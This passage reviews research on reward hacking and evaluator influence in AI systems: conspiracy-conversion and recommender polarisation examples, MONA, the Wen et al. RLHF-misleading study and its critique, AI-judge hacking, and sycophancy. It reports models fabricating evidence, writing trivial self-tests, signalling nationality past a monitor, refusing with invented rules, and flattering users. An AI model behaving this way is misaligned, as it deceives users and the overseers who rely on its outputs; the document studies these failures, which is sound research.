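The designer in this example wanted diamonds, so there is a correct reward function. People's preferences may not determine one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob values the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, who values each further exposure at +100. The total is positive from the third exposure on, so a system that maximises the sum of Bob's own ratings converts him. The original Bob would never want to see this material and the converted Bob always would, so no policy is best by both their standards. Anyone who calls the converted Bob's ratings mistaken first has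 to decide whose standard counts.

### Two tests

Two questions help to tell the failures apart:

- **Carry-over:** does the evaluator afterwards judge other outputs differently?
- **Correction:** does the evaluator withdraw the verdict when shown the missing fact?

| Case | Carry-over | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Program that passes weak tests | No | Yes, after seeing an input on which it fails |
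| Invented statistics | Some, on the same subject | Usually, on learning that the figures are invented |
| Flattery | Little after one compliment, more after many | Partly |
| Habit-forming feed | Yes | No, because no fact need be missing |

The program is a clear case of exploiting an evaluator's error, because the tests stay the same and a programmer who sees the program fail will reject it.

Invented statistics also work mainly by exploiting an evaluator's error, but they leave a false belief behind. Someone who accepts a made-up figure will find later answers that agree with it more plausible. Correcting the figure may not undo all of this, since the reader may already have drawn other conclusions from it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) cites research in which people rated a fake news story as more accurate after they had seen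 it before.

Flattery can both exploit an evaluator's errors and change the evaluator. A user who learns of a serious flaw in their business plan will probably stop believing the plan is good, but may still be glad the chatbot was kind. After many compliments, the same user may find an ordinary, honest answer cold and rate it lower than they once would have.

A feed can become a habit without anyone deceiving the user, who may know exactly how many hours it takes up and still open it again. Habits form slowly, and Carroll and colleagues noted in their 2023 paper on manipulation that a recommender cannot make anyone addicted with a single recommendation.

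Carry-over isn't a fault in itself. A good statistics lesson also changes how someone judges later answers, and makes them harder to fool.

### Why no human evaluator is completely fixed

Reading an answer always changes a person's beliefs, if only about the answer. A human evaluator's r(x) is therefore a verdict that the person reaches after x has already affected them:

r(x) = verdict on x in state f(x, s₀)

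Here s₀ is the person's state before reading. If the evaluator starts in the same state for every output, r(x) is still a fixed function, but some of its high scores come from persuasion. For this reason, Carroll and colleagues (2024) liken ordinary RLHF to an objective that scores everything by the preferences a person ends up with. Such an objective places no limit on how the person reaches those preferences, so it can reward flattery, an authoritative tone or hiding information, as long as the person approves at the end.

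The two failures therefore differ in how long a change lasts and what it affects. A false belief about one program raises that program's score and has little effect afterward, but a change in someone's mood, trust or standards can raise the scores of many later outputs, even on unrelated subjects.

The training method also affects whether a system can change its evaluator. When developers train against a fixed reward model, the system's replies cannot change that model during training, although it may have inherited the annotators' weakness for persuasive answers. When they train on users' reactions, the same person rates one reply and then the next, so a reply that has a lasting effect on that person can raise later ratings.

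People's preferences also change without any AI system, so the 2024 framework compares how a person's preferences evolve with the system to how they would evolve if the system always did nothing. Any difference counts as influence. By this definition a good teacher influences pupils, so influence is not necessarily harmful.

### An invented example: three turns of conversation

Suppose a chatbot will talk to a user for three turns and can send either of two messages. Message A answers the user's question plainly. Message B also says that the user's friends don't really understand them. The user slightly dislikes this remark at first, but then relies more on the chatbot and rates its replies higher.

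| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Message B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

If training scores each turn separately, A wins the first turn by 0.7 to 0.6. If training adds up the whole conversation, B wins by 2.4 to 2.1. Developers often count later rewards for less, multiplying the reward by a number γ between 0 and 1 for each turn of delay. B's advantage is then

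−0.1 + 0.2γ + 0.2γ²

which is positive whenever γ is above about 0.37. Even a system that counts the next turn for only half as much as the current one would favour B.

Carroll and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2024 for a system that can change a person's preferences once and permanently. If the average reward per turn after the change is higher than the best average without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy causes the change, because the extra reward in later turns eventually outweighs any reward lost in making it.

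Short horizons are not necessarily safe, because they leave out the delayed costs of influence as well as its delayed rewards. Suppose the chatbot can also send message C, an exciting but empty teaser that earns 0.8 at first and then 0.5 twice, because the user feels cheated. Scoring single turns favours C over A, while summing the scores puts C behind, at 1.8. Clickbait works much like this, and avoiding it was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons in its recommender.

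### Reading incentives from a causal diagram

Researchers use causal influence diagrams to identify which parts of the world a system has a reason to influence. They draw the system's decisions as squares, its rewards as diamonds and everything else as circles, with an arrow wherever one thing affects another. Later work relies on the definition of an "instrumental control incentive" in *Agent Incentives* (2021). A system can have this incentive over something only if a path of arrows runs from a decision, through that thing, to a reward.

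In the three-turn example, two of the paths are

message 1 → approval at turn 1

message 1 → user's state at turn 2 → approval at turn 2

If the reward is the sum of all approval, the lower path ends in a reward, and the chatbot may have an incentive to change the user's state. If the reward for message 1 is only the approval at turn 1, the lower path no longer ends in a reward for that message. But the user's state while reading message 1 still affects approval at turn 1, so persuasion within a single turn can increase the reward in both cases.

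Such a diagram can rule an incentive out but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. If the diagram omits an arrow that should be there, it can also hide a real incentive. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, show how easily this happens. Two students click on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appear in the pictures. A recommender that records only clicks has the same data on both, but they will react differently to an article about national politics. A diagram that contains only the recorded clicks therefore leaves out the students' interests, so it cannot show how recommendations could change those interests to get more clicks later.

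Kasirzadeh and Evans also propose testing whether a system uses such a path by comparing it with the system the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on people's interests. If the two ever make different recommendations in the same situation, the first exploits its influence. Researchers can make this comparison in a simulation, but not exactly on real users.

### Selection can bring long-term influence back

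Scoring single turns removes the incentive to send message B, but a developer can bring it back without noticing by choosing between versions of the chatbot based on average approval over whole conversations. If one version always sends A and averages 0.7, and another always sends B and averages 0.8, the developer keeps the second, although neither version planned beyond the current turn.

Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this effect with population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In one test, an agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating took away half a point immediately and added a full point on the next turn. The agents learned only from the current turn's reward, so they should always have defected, and without the copying step they nearly always did. With copying and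 a large population, they often cooperated, because agents that happened to cooperate scored higher and were copied more.

The same thing can happen without copying. Krueger and colleagues also tested Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, and set it to ignore future rewards. In three of five runs the agent still cooperated 80–90% of the time. An agent that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so it tends to receive the reward from its earlier choice while cooperating again, and the method wrongly attributes that reward to the current choice.

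They then simulated a news recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. Selection among 20 recommenders made their click predictions more accurate, but users' interests also changed faster and further. At equal accuracy, selection changed interests more than ordinary training did only when accuracy was above 60%, and changed them less below that level.

To fix this, the researchers moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any sacrifice benefited another learner. This worked in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation. Developers who retrain chatbots on user ratings don't use exactly the training procedure that this remedy was meant to fix, but they come close if they compare versions over weeks, long enough for each version to have changed its own users.

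### Evidence from recommender systems

Before chatbots became common, this research mainly studied recommender systems, measuring approval by clicks or viewing time. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose preferences gradually shifted towards whatever they expected the system to offer. They trained one recommender to maximise engagement at each step and another to maximise it over the whole interaction. A third also optimised over the whole interaction, but part of its reward came from recommendations that would have suited the users' original preferences, or the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

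| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original preferences | Value by preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, rewarded for staying close | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by pushing users towards a narrow range of preferences that made their choices easy to predict. Judging by their original preferences, users would have placed no value on what it chose for them. The single-step recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. The researchers designed the simulation so that a long-horizon system would benefit from changing preferences, and they caution that this may not hold in real settings.

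Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that showed each user 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Following research on social media, they assumed that articles from the opposing side make people more attached to their own. A Q-learning system trained on clicks learned to identify left-wing users and then show them mostly right-wing articles, which earned few clicks but deepened their attachment to the left. Afterwards it collected clicks by recommending left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users and learned no such strategy for centrists.

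Nobody told the system to polarise anyone, so the experiment supports the claim that ordinary training can produce such a strategy. It doesn't show that real platforms do this, because the simulated users responded to opposing articles in one simple way that the researchers chose, while real users may ignore such articles or leave. Direct evidence is scarce partly because outside researchers need a platform's permission to measure its effects, and companies rarely give it when the findings could embarrass them.

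### Remedies and their costs

Better checking helps when a system exploits an evaluator's errors. Developers can write harder tests, give evaluators more time, or correct the labels and retrain the judge, as Zhao and colleagues did with the judge that accepted empty openings. The same approach can fail once a system has changed its evaluators, because new feedback reflects their changed preferences. A reward model retrained on Bob's ratings after his conversion would learn that he wants conspiracy theories.

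Freezing the reward model earlier avoids this, but it can trap people in preferences they would have outgrown. The 2024 paper gives the example of a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a patient who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns even if the patient would later have questioned them.

A more selective approach is to leave the influence on people out of the reward calculation. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) does this for what it calls "delicate" parts of the world, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. It calculates the reward as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under a default action. In the three-turn example, one could score every turn as the user would have scored it at the start. Message B would then score 0.6 on each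 turn, or 1.8 in total, which is less than A's total.

They illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path, which is worth 10 points, while the long path is worth 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent trained with the path-specific objective takes the long one, because its reward is calculated as if the person were still in the way. It still responds to the actual state of the world, so it uses the short path if the person falls in for some other reason.

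The method removes the incentive to change people, but people may change anyway. When Farquhar, Carey and Everitt applied it to the simulated news recommender, there was no meaningful loss of accuracy and users' preferences drifted more slowly, but they still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because simulated users always grew more interested in what they saw. Developers need a model of how people would have changed without the system's influence, and experiments alone can supply this only for effects one step ahead. A crude model also does harm. For example, if it assumes that preferences stay constant, someone who becomes interested in politics independently will keep getting recommendations for their old interests.

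Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a method at Google DeepMind that changes how a system learns to plan. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary agent's reward for a step includes everything that the step leads to later. Under MONA, the reward is

immediate result + overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later

The system can still learn to take steps that pay off later, but only if the overseer recognises beforehand that they are worthwhile.

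In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then a program, which the researchers scored by how many of those tests it passed. The model could therefore weaken its own evaluator. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. The MONA-trained model had a lower measured score but wrote better programs, although both methods used the same feedback.

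In another experiment, a model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the rewritten version. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to pass the information on through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

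The protection disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers ran a frozen copy of the model on each rewritten application and rewarded the rewrite based on the copy's decision. The model learned to signal nationality to the copy. A developer who approves each chatbot reply based on how satisfied the user is a month later would probably recreate the problem.

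MONA also doesn't prevent single-step failures. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues point out that a chatbot could still choose a reply that flatters the user, and that the system still has an incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval. If that person is the user, MONA would still remove the incentive to influence them now in order to get higher ratings in later turns, because those ratings don't count towards the reward for an earlier reply. This would be true even if the user never noticed the danger. But each reply could still win approval by misleading them. The method may also reduce performance, since a system cannot learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't recognise its value. The researchers doubt that MONA could have produced the famous 37th move by the Go program AlphaGo, which baffled experts until they understood how strong it was. They advised against using the method on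 the systems of 2025, whose risks they considered too limited to justify the loss of performance.

None of these methods determines which changes in people are welcome. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues compares eight possible objectives and finds that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious allows a system to influence someone only if the person would prefer the result to having no system under every set of preferences they could come to hold. This would allow a tutor whose lessons a pupil values both before and after taking them, but in Bob's case it allows the system only to do nothing.

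## The experiment on models that became better at convincing evaluators

Researchers can test whether training has made a model's answers better or only more convincing by giving it tasks with known solutions and asking people to judge its answers without seeing those solutions. Wen and colleagues did this with two language models and about 150 hours of human judging. Their 2024 paper, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, is often cited as evidence that RLHF can teach a model to mislead people. A later re-examination found serious faults in how they trained the models.

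### Two tasks with known answers

The reading task used multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a collection whose passages average 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Three to five people without a time limit had determined the right answer to each question. Wen and colleagues kept two options per question, the right answer and the wrong one that had received the most votes. The model had to choose one and write an argument for it.

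The programming task used APPS, a collection of difficult coding problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

Both models had 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, which was small even in 2024. Llama 2, for the reading task, first learned to imitate 531 example answers with their arguments. DeepSeek Coder learned from 2,148 correct programs. Both then went through reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm for RLHF. There were three training scores:

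- The general reward model for reading learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users pick the better of two answers to their own questions.
- The task-specific reward model for reading learned from 8,525 human judgments of arguments about such questions, which an earlier study had collected without a time limit.
- The programming score was 1 if a program passed the problem's two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

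The programming score imitates how people check programs. In a pilot study, evaluators mainly wrote simple tests, averaging 2.4 per program. When people later judged the models' programs, their verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the two-test score, close to the 0.63 between evaluators. The correlation with full correctness was only 0.49, so human approval followed two easy tests more closely than it followed correctness.

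### How people judged the outputs

Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers for the reading task, including teachers, writers, editors and students, and kept the 35 who did well enough in a trial round. They dropped people who tended to agree blindly with the model. For the programming task they hired 20 evaluators, mainly computer science and electronic engineering students, and kept ten. These evaluators were probably more careful than typical chatbot users.

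Evaluators had three minutes for each reading question, with access to the passage, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and nobody judged the same question twice. On the reading task, they earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. Evaluators rated their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and only ratings above 50% counted as approval.

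Each task had 250 test questions. To compare false positive rates fairly, the researchers used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Their sampling method implies about 100 such questions in each setting, so the rates could easily be off by several percentage points.

### More approval without more correct answers

RLHF raised approval in all three settings and hardly changed correctness.

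| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong judgments, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the programming task, approval and wrong judgments rose by almost the same amount. This would happen if nearly all the extra approval went to wrong programs, because accepting one more wrong program adds one approval and one error. With the task-specific reward model, wrong judgments rose much more than approval did. Since correctness barely changed, evaluators must also have rejected more right answers, and their judgments were wrong more than half the time.

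The error rate rose for most evaluators, so a few gullible ones are unlikely to have produced these results. In reading, it rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model and 76% with the general one, and in programming it rose for 90%. The rise was clearly significant for reading (p = 0.003 in both settings) but only just significant for programming (p = 0.049), which had ten evaluators. People tried at least as hard after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after, spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds instead of 540), and wrote slightly more tests.

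Evaluators also became more confident in wrong answers. On the reading task, more of them gave a wrong answer 100% confidence. On programming, the increase was mostly at 75% confidence, perhaps because evaluators knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of errors.

### What the models learned to do

The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or even supported the other answer, so evaluators noticed it. Afterwards it was more convincing. In a question about the economics of open-access publishing, the trained model defended the wrong answer with made-up statistics, and an evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics" pointed that way. The trained model also quoted real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even evaluators who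 checked the quotations.

The model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other partway through an argument, which it stopped doing after RLHF. It still made logical mistakes, but they were harder to spot, such as one false step in a chain of plausible ones. Many of these changes would also improve an honest argument, which should be consistent and use relevant evidence. They did harm here because the model's answers were correct no more often than before.

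The programming model learned to write wrong programs that passed the tests evaluators tried. Those tests were new to it, but they resembled the two easy ones it had been rewarded for passing. Its programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, and made fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators looked for first. In one example, the program written before RLHF passed 58.1% of the problem's tests, and its layout was clear enough that an evaluator found the missing case without running anything. The program written after RLHF passed only 32.6%, but the evaluator couldn't follow it, so they wrote three tests and accepted it when it passed them all.

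### Training on correctness instead

A general defect in the training could also explain why the model didn't improve. To test this, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with true correctness as the reward, then repeated the human evaluation on 160 of the 250 questions. This time correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than before.

On the reading task, evaluators more often said they were unsure, because the reward ignored the arguments, which remained unconvincing. On the programming task, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better.

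This control shows that the training software could make the models more accurate, and that the original scores caused much of the misleading behaviour. But those scores may have rewarded wrong answers because they reflected human weaknesses, as the researchers believed, or because they lacked the information needed to tell right from wrong. Replacing them with the truth removes both defects, so the control cannot separate the two explanations.

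### A detector that failed

Researchers have also tried to detect bad behaviour with probes, which are simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity. One probe compares a model's activity when it affirms that it is a helpful AI with its activity when it denies this, then checks which of the two its activity resembles more as it produces later outputs. This probe had scored 99.3% on a "sleeper agent", where random guessing would score 50%. Other researchers had deliberately trained the sleeper agent to write flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appeared in its instructions.

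Wen and colleagues replaced the simple detector with a small neural network, tried many settings and reported the best result. The network was still hardly better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF. They concluded that methods that detect deliberately induced deception may not detect the kind that arises in ordinary training.

The probe's failure has at least two possible explanations. The sleeper agent's trigger may have put it into a distinctive internal state, while the RLHF model was in much the same state whether its programs were right or wrong. Or the RLHF model may have represented its mistakes in a form this probe could not detect. The result shows the risk of testing detectors only on artificial cases, but it provides little evidence about whether the RLHF model internally distinguished its wrong programs from its right ones.

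### What the model and its reward model could see

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) posted a critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which later appeared at ICLR 2026. They had wanted to build on the experiment. They reran the reading task with the general reward model and reproduced the main pattern, in which the score rose during training while accuracy slipped. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The published starting model, before any reinforcement learning, already answered B to 88.5% of the questions.

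One explanation is in the code, which cut the text off at 482 tokens, about a tenth of an average passage, so the model usually saw only the beginning of a story. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check, it judged the shortened text insufficient to determine the right answer for about 86 to 88% of questions. On such questions, a model can do little better than guess and defend its guess.

The reward model was in a worse position because it didn't receive the story. It scored the model's argument given only the question and the two options, so it couldn't check any of the argument. The task-specific reward model also lacked the story when it was trained on human judgments. The original paper's appendix lists these inputs, but the main text doesn't mention that the story is missing.

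A reward model can learn what convincing arguments look like without being able to check them, and a model can learn to write such arguments without being able to find the right answer. The training therefore closely matched the case in which a model cannot find the truth and can raise its score only by being more persuasive. This also made one of the reported results almost inevitable, because a model that always answers A is right about half the time however much its arguments improve.

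The control trained on correctness complicates this account. If it used the same shortened stories, its gains must have come from the minority of questions that the opening answered, or from clues in the options. In that case, the model could still have learned to be a little more accurate, but the original scores didn't reward it.

The programming task had milder problems. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were too long for the model's input and were cut off at the end. The model could also write at most 384 tokens, which may have favored dense programs and could help explain why the code became harder to read.

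### The repaired reading experiment

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the reading experiment. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that can take in much longer texts. They also told the model to reason before answering instead of afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had moved from about 52% to about 50%. The learned score rose as well, so training on it now did what a developer would want.

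Because they had changed several things at once, they also tested the new model and instructions with the old faults restored, so the stories were again too short and the reward model again received none of them. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains why the model couldn't become more accurate. But the earlier pattern of a rising score with falling accuracy did not return, even though the information was still missing.

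This second finding conflicts with the critics' own summary, which attributes the pattern entirely to the missing information. The newer model or the new instructions must also have mattered, and no further run separated the two. Chandna and colleagues reasonably take the result as a sign that the original finding was fragile, because it depended on an older model or on details of the instructions. But they define failure as a rising score with falling accuracy, whereas the claim that models learn to mislead requires only that people approve more wrong answers while accuracy stays the same. A model whose accuracy stayed at chance could still be learning to write more persuasive arguments, and only a test with human evaluators could show whether it was.

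They did not repeat the human study. They argue that a model must learn to exploit its reward model before it can mislead people in the same way, so a model that fails to do the first is unlikely to do the second. They also did not rerun the training with the task-specific reward model, although it had the same defect and produced the largest rise in the false positive rate. For programming, they measured the starting model's accuracy and counted how many texts the code cut short, but did not train any models. Each run of the reading experiment took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, which is more than a small academic budget could usually cover.

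The critique therefore weakens the original study's programming result the least. The programming score came from running tests, so it did not depend on a reward model that lacked the story. The critics said they would be somewhat surprised if the shortened texts explained most of the effect in programming.

### The reply, and what "unintended" means

The original researchers replied that cutting texts short is common in popular reinforcement learning software, and that many companies without the resources of the largest laboratories may face the same problem. They said they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. They also said they had not instructed the models to deceive, trained them on deceptive examples, or explicitly rewarded deception. They regard intentionality as a spectrum and maintain that their results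 fall at the unintended end.

The point about limited information has some merit. Nobody can read a 5,000-token passage carefully in three minutes, so the human evaluators in the study couldn't check everything either. But they could look up a quotation, which the reward model could not do. In the earlier work that the reply cites as a precedent, judges who lacked the full story had other help, such as an opponent arguing the other side or a tool that marked which quotations were genuine.

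The reply also describes the study as a "model organism", a term borrowed from biology for an example deliberately constructed to study a problem. The paper had described the training as standard practice and criticised earlier studies for departing from it. Someone who read only the paper would not have expected the reward model to be missing the text it was supposed to judge.

Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "unintended". It can mean that the developers didn't want the behaviour. If the shortened texts were mistakes, as the critics think, then nobody wanted to create an incentive to mislead, and the resulting behaviour was unintended in this sense. "Unintended" can also mean that ordinary training would produce the behaviour. The critics have the stronger case here, since a developer who noticed that the model couldn't see the relevant text would normally fix the problem.

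Other experiments show why a spectrum is more useful than two categories. At one end, researchers tell a model to deceive its evaluators or train it on examples of harmful behaviour. Next come studies that reward something close to manipulation without asking for it. Wei and colleagues rewarded their prosecutor models only for changing the juror's mind, and the models then also fabricated more when trying to persuade people to view a house or change their diet, tasks they had not been trained on. Wen's reading experiment rewarded arguments that convinced a reward model with no access to the story, which is less direct, but honest arguments still had little chance of scoring well. At the far end, a developer uses an imperfect but reasonable score, gives the system everything it needs to answer correctly, and still gets misleading answers.

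### What the criticism changes

The general argument depends on a gap between approval and true quality, and the human study is evidence of one whether or not the training was realistic. Evaluators who had been screened, paid for accuracy and given access to the text or the program accepted 48% to 70% of the wrong outputs from models trained with RLHF. The repaired experiment doesn't contradict this, because it didn't measure human judgments. The human study also supports the premise that a system can produce misleading outputs, since the reading model was already inventing evidence before RLHF.

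The criticism matters most for the premise that training favours misleading outputs over honest ones. It did in the original setup, but training favoured accuracy in the repaired one, where the model had the information to answer correctly and the reward model could recognise a correct answer. Together, the two experiments suggest that the information available during training can determine the outcome. They don't show how often developers of commercial systems withhold such information, and the rises of 18 to 24 points in the false positive rate are not an estimate of RLHF's usual effect. The critics expect the effect in standard training to be considerably smaller.

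The shortened texts may still resemble some real situations. A chatbot often receives questions it lacks the information to answer, and a person rating its reply may lack that information too. A good reply would admit the uncertainty, but the reading task required the model to choose one of two options and defend it.

Whether this outcome, or any habit of fabricating evidence that training has reinforced, counts as manipulation depends on the definition. The developers did not intend to mislead anyone, and the experiment did not show that the models intended to.

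Chandna and colleagues agree that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. They consider this clear in theory and say it has already happened in deployed systems, though with feedback from users instead of paid annotators. Carroll also co-wrote the work on user feedback and the research on systems that change people's preferences. The critics object to using this experiment as evidence of how often feedback from annotators leads models to mislead people.

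### Later experiments with AI judges

Later studies have tested for the same pattern without hiding the information needed to answer correctly. They use mathematics problems or general requests, and they cost less to run because another AI model replaces the human evaluator.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two very small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. The judge saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the official answer. Wang tested 12 combinations of model and judge. Judges accepted more answers after training in all 11 cases where Wang recorded the acceptance rate, but accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points.

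| Judge for the 0.5-billion-parameter model | Answers accepted, before and after | Answers that were correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (1 billion parameters) | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Medium (3 billion parameters) | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Strong (7 billion parameters) | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Judges that were better at telling right from wrong solutions at the start were fooled less in the end. But even the strong judge came to accept about half of the wrong answers. In one wrong answer, every step was right except the last, where the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

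Wang also trained both models on the official answers. The larger one improved by about five points, so the judge was the reason it otherwise made no progress. The smaller one showed no clear improvement. Its flat accuracy is therefore weak evidence about judges, but the fall to 2% is stronger evidence, because training on the official answers hardly changed its accuracy. A model that cannot learn the task in the time available will look as if it has learned only to persuade. The critics found the same problem in the reading experiment.

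Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, worked with much stronger systems at Google DeepMind. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics with a smaller model, Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge solved about two thirds of the problems on its own. The trained model started slightly below that level and reached a peak accuracy of 72.6% on new problems, compared with 77.3% when the reward was based on the official answers.

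After its peak, the model's accuracy declined while the judge's score kept rising, and the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a single run, then, the model first learned to be right and later learned to convince the judge. This fits the argument better than either side's reading experiment does, because the model had everything it needed to improve, and did improve before optimizing for the score made it less accurate. Kenton and colleagues point out that a developer without the official answers could not tell when to stop.

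These studies leave open whether tricks that work on an AI judge also work on anyone else. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that such tricks can work on other AI judges. They trained small judges to imitate the verdicts of a larger model, then trained other models against the small judges. When the small judges gave scores without reasoning first, the larger model's ratings followed the familiar pattern of falling as the training scores rose. When the small judges reasoned first, the larger model's ratings rose too.

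Much of that improvement turned out to be spurious. The trained models had learned to refuse requests by citing invented rules and to vouch for their own refusals. In a creative writing test, GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training, preferred one such model's outputs to those of a much stronger model about 90% of the time. A person who had asked for a story would be very unlikely to agree. Shared weaknesses among AI judges are therefore poor evidence of weaknesses in people. None of the three studies used human evaluators, so the finding that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing to people still rests on the original experiment's 45 evaluators.

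## Models trained on the ratings of their users

The best-documented misleading behaviour in deployed chatbots is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A sycophantic chatbot gives up a correct answer when the user doubts it, or praises a weak argument because the user wrote it.

### Do people prefer agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The chatbots gave warmer feedback on a text when the user claimed to like it and cooler feedback when the user claimed to dislike it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

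Developers had trained all five models on human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause there. They took 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, a public collection of human preferences from Anthropic, and had GPT-4 describe how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then fitted a statistical model to predict which response people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, although no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6%. Truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen, other things being equal, which leaves open what happens when truthfulness and agreement conflict.

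To create such conflicts, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote replies to users who believed them. Some replies corrected the user and others agreed convincingly. The reward model behind Claude 2, which had learned from both human and AI judgments, preferred agreement to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that also explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose agreement 45% of the time. Crowd workers also preferred the explained corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers had no internet access and were not the people who held the misconceptions.

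Later evidence suggests that people's preference for agreement is weaker than this might imply. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined 41,783 interactions from three collections of human preferences. They also assessed whether each user's claim deserved agreement, since agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic. In hh-rlhf, the preferred response agreed with the user more than the rejected one did in 35.5% of comparisons and less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection of judgments from annotators in five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right.

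The exceptions are more relevant to sycophancy. When users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the gap was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in hh-rlhf and −2.3 in Community Alignment. People on Chatbot Arena rate answers to their own questions, so this fits the expectation that users reward undeserved agreement more than annotators do. But the three collections also differ in their questions and instructions, and we can't separate those effects from the effect of who gave the ratings.

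### How training amplifies a preference for agreement

A modest preference in the data can have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. They consider a user with a false belief and divide the possible replies into those that agree and those that don't. Under the usual penalty of strength λ for moving away from the starting model, training changes the share of agreeing replies by

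p × (1 − p) × (M_agree − M_correct) / Z

Here p is the share of agreeing replies before training, M_agree and M_correct are the averages of exp(score / λ) within each group, and Z is the same average over all replies.

If agreeing replies always score half a point more than corrections and λ is 0.5, a model that agreed 20% of the time before training will agree about 40% of the time afterwards. A model that agreed 1% of the time will reach only 2.7%, because p × (1 − p) is close to zero when p is 1%. Models that already know the facts and stick to them are therefore largely protected.

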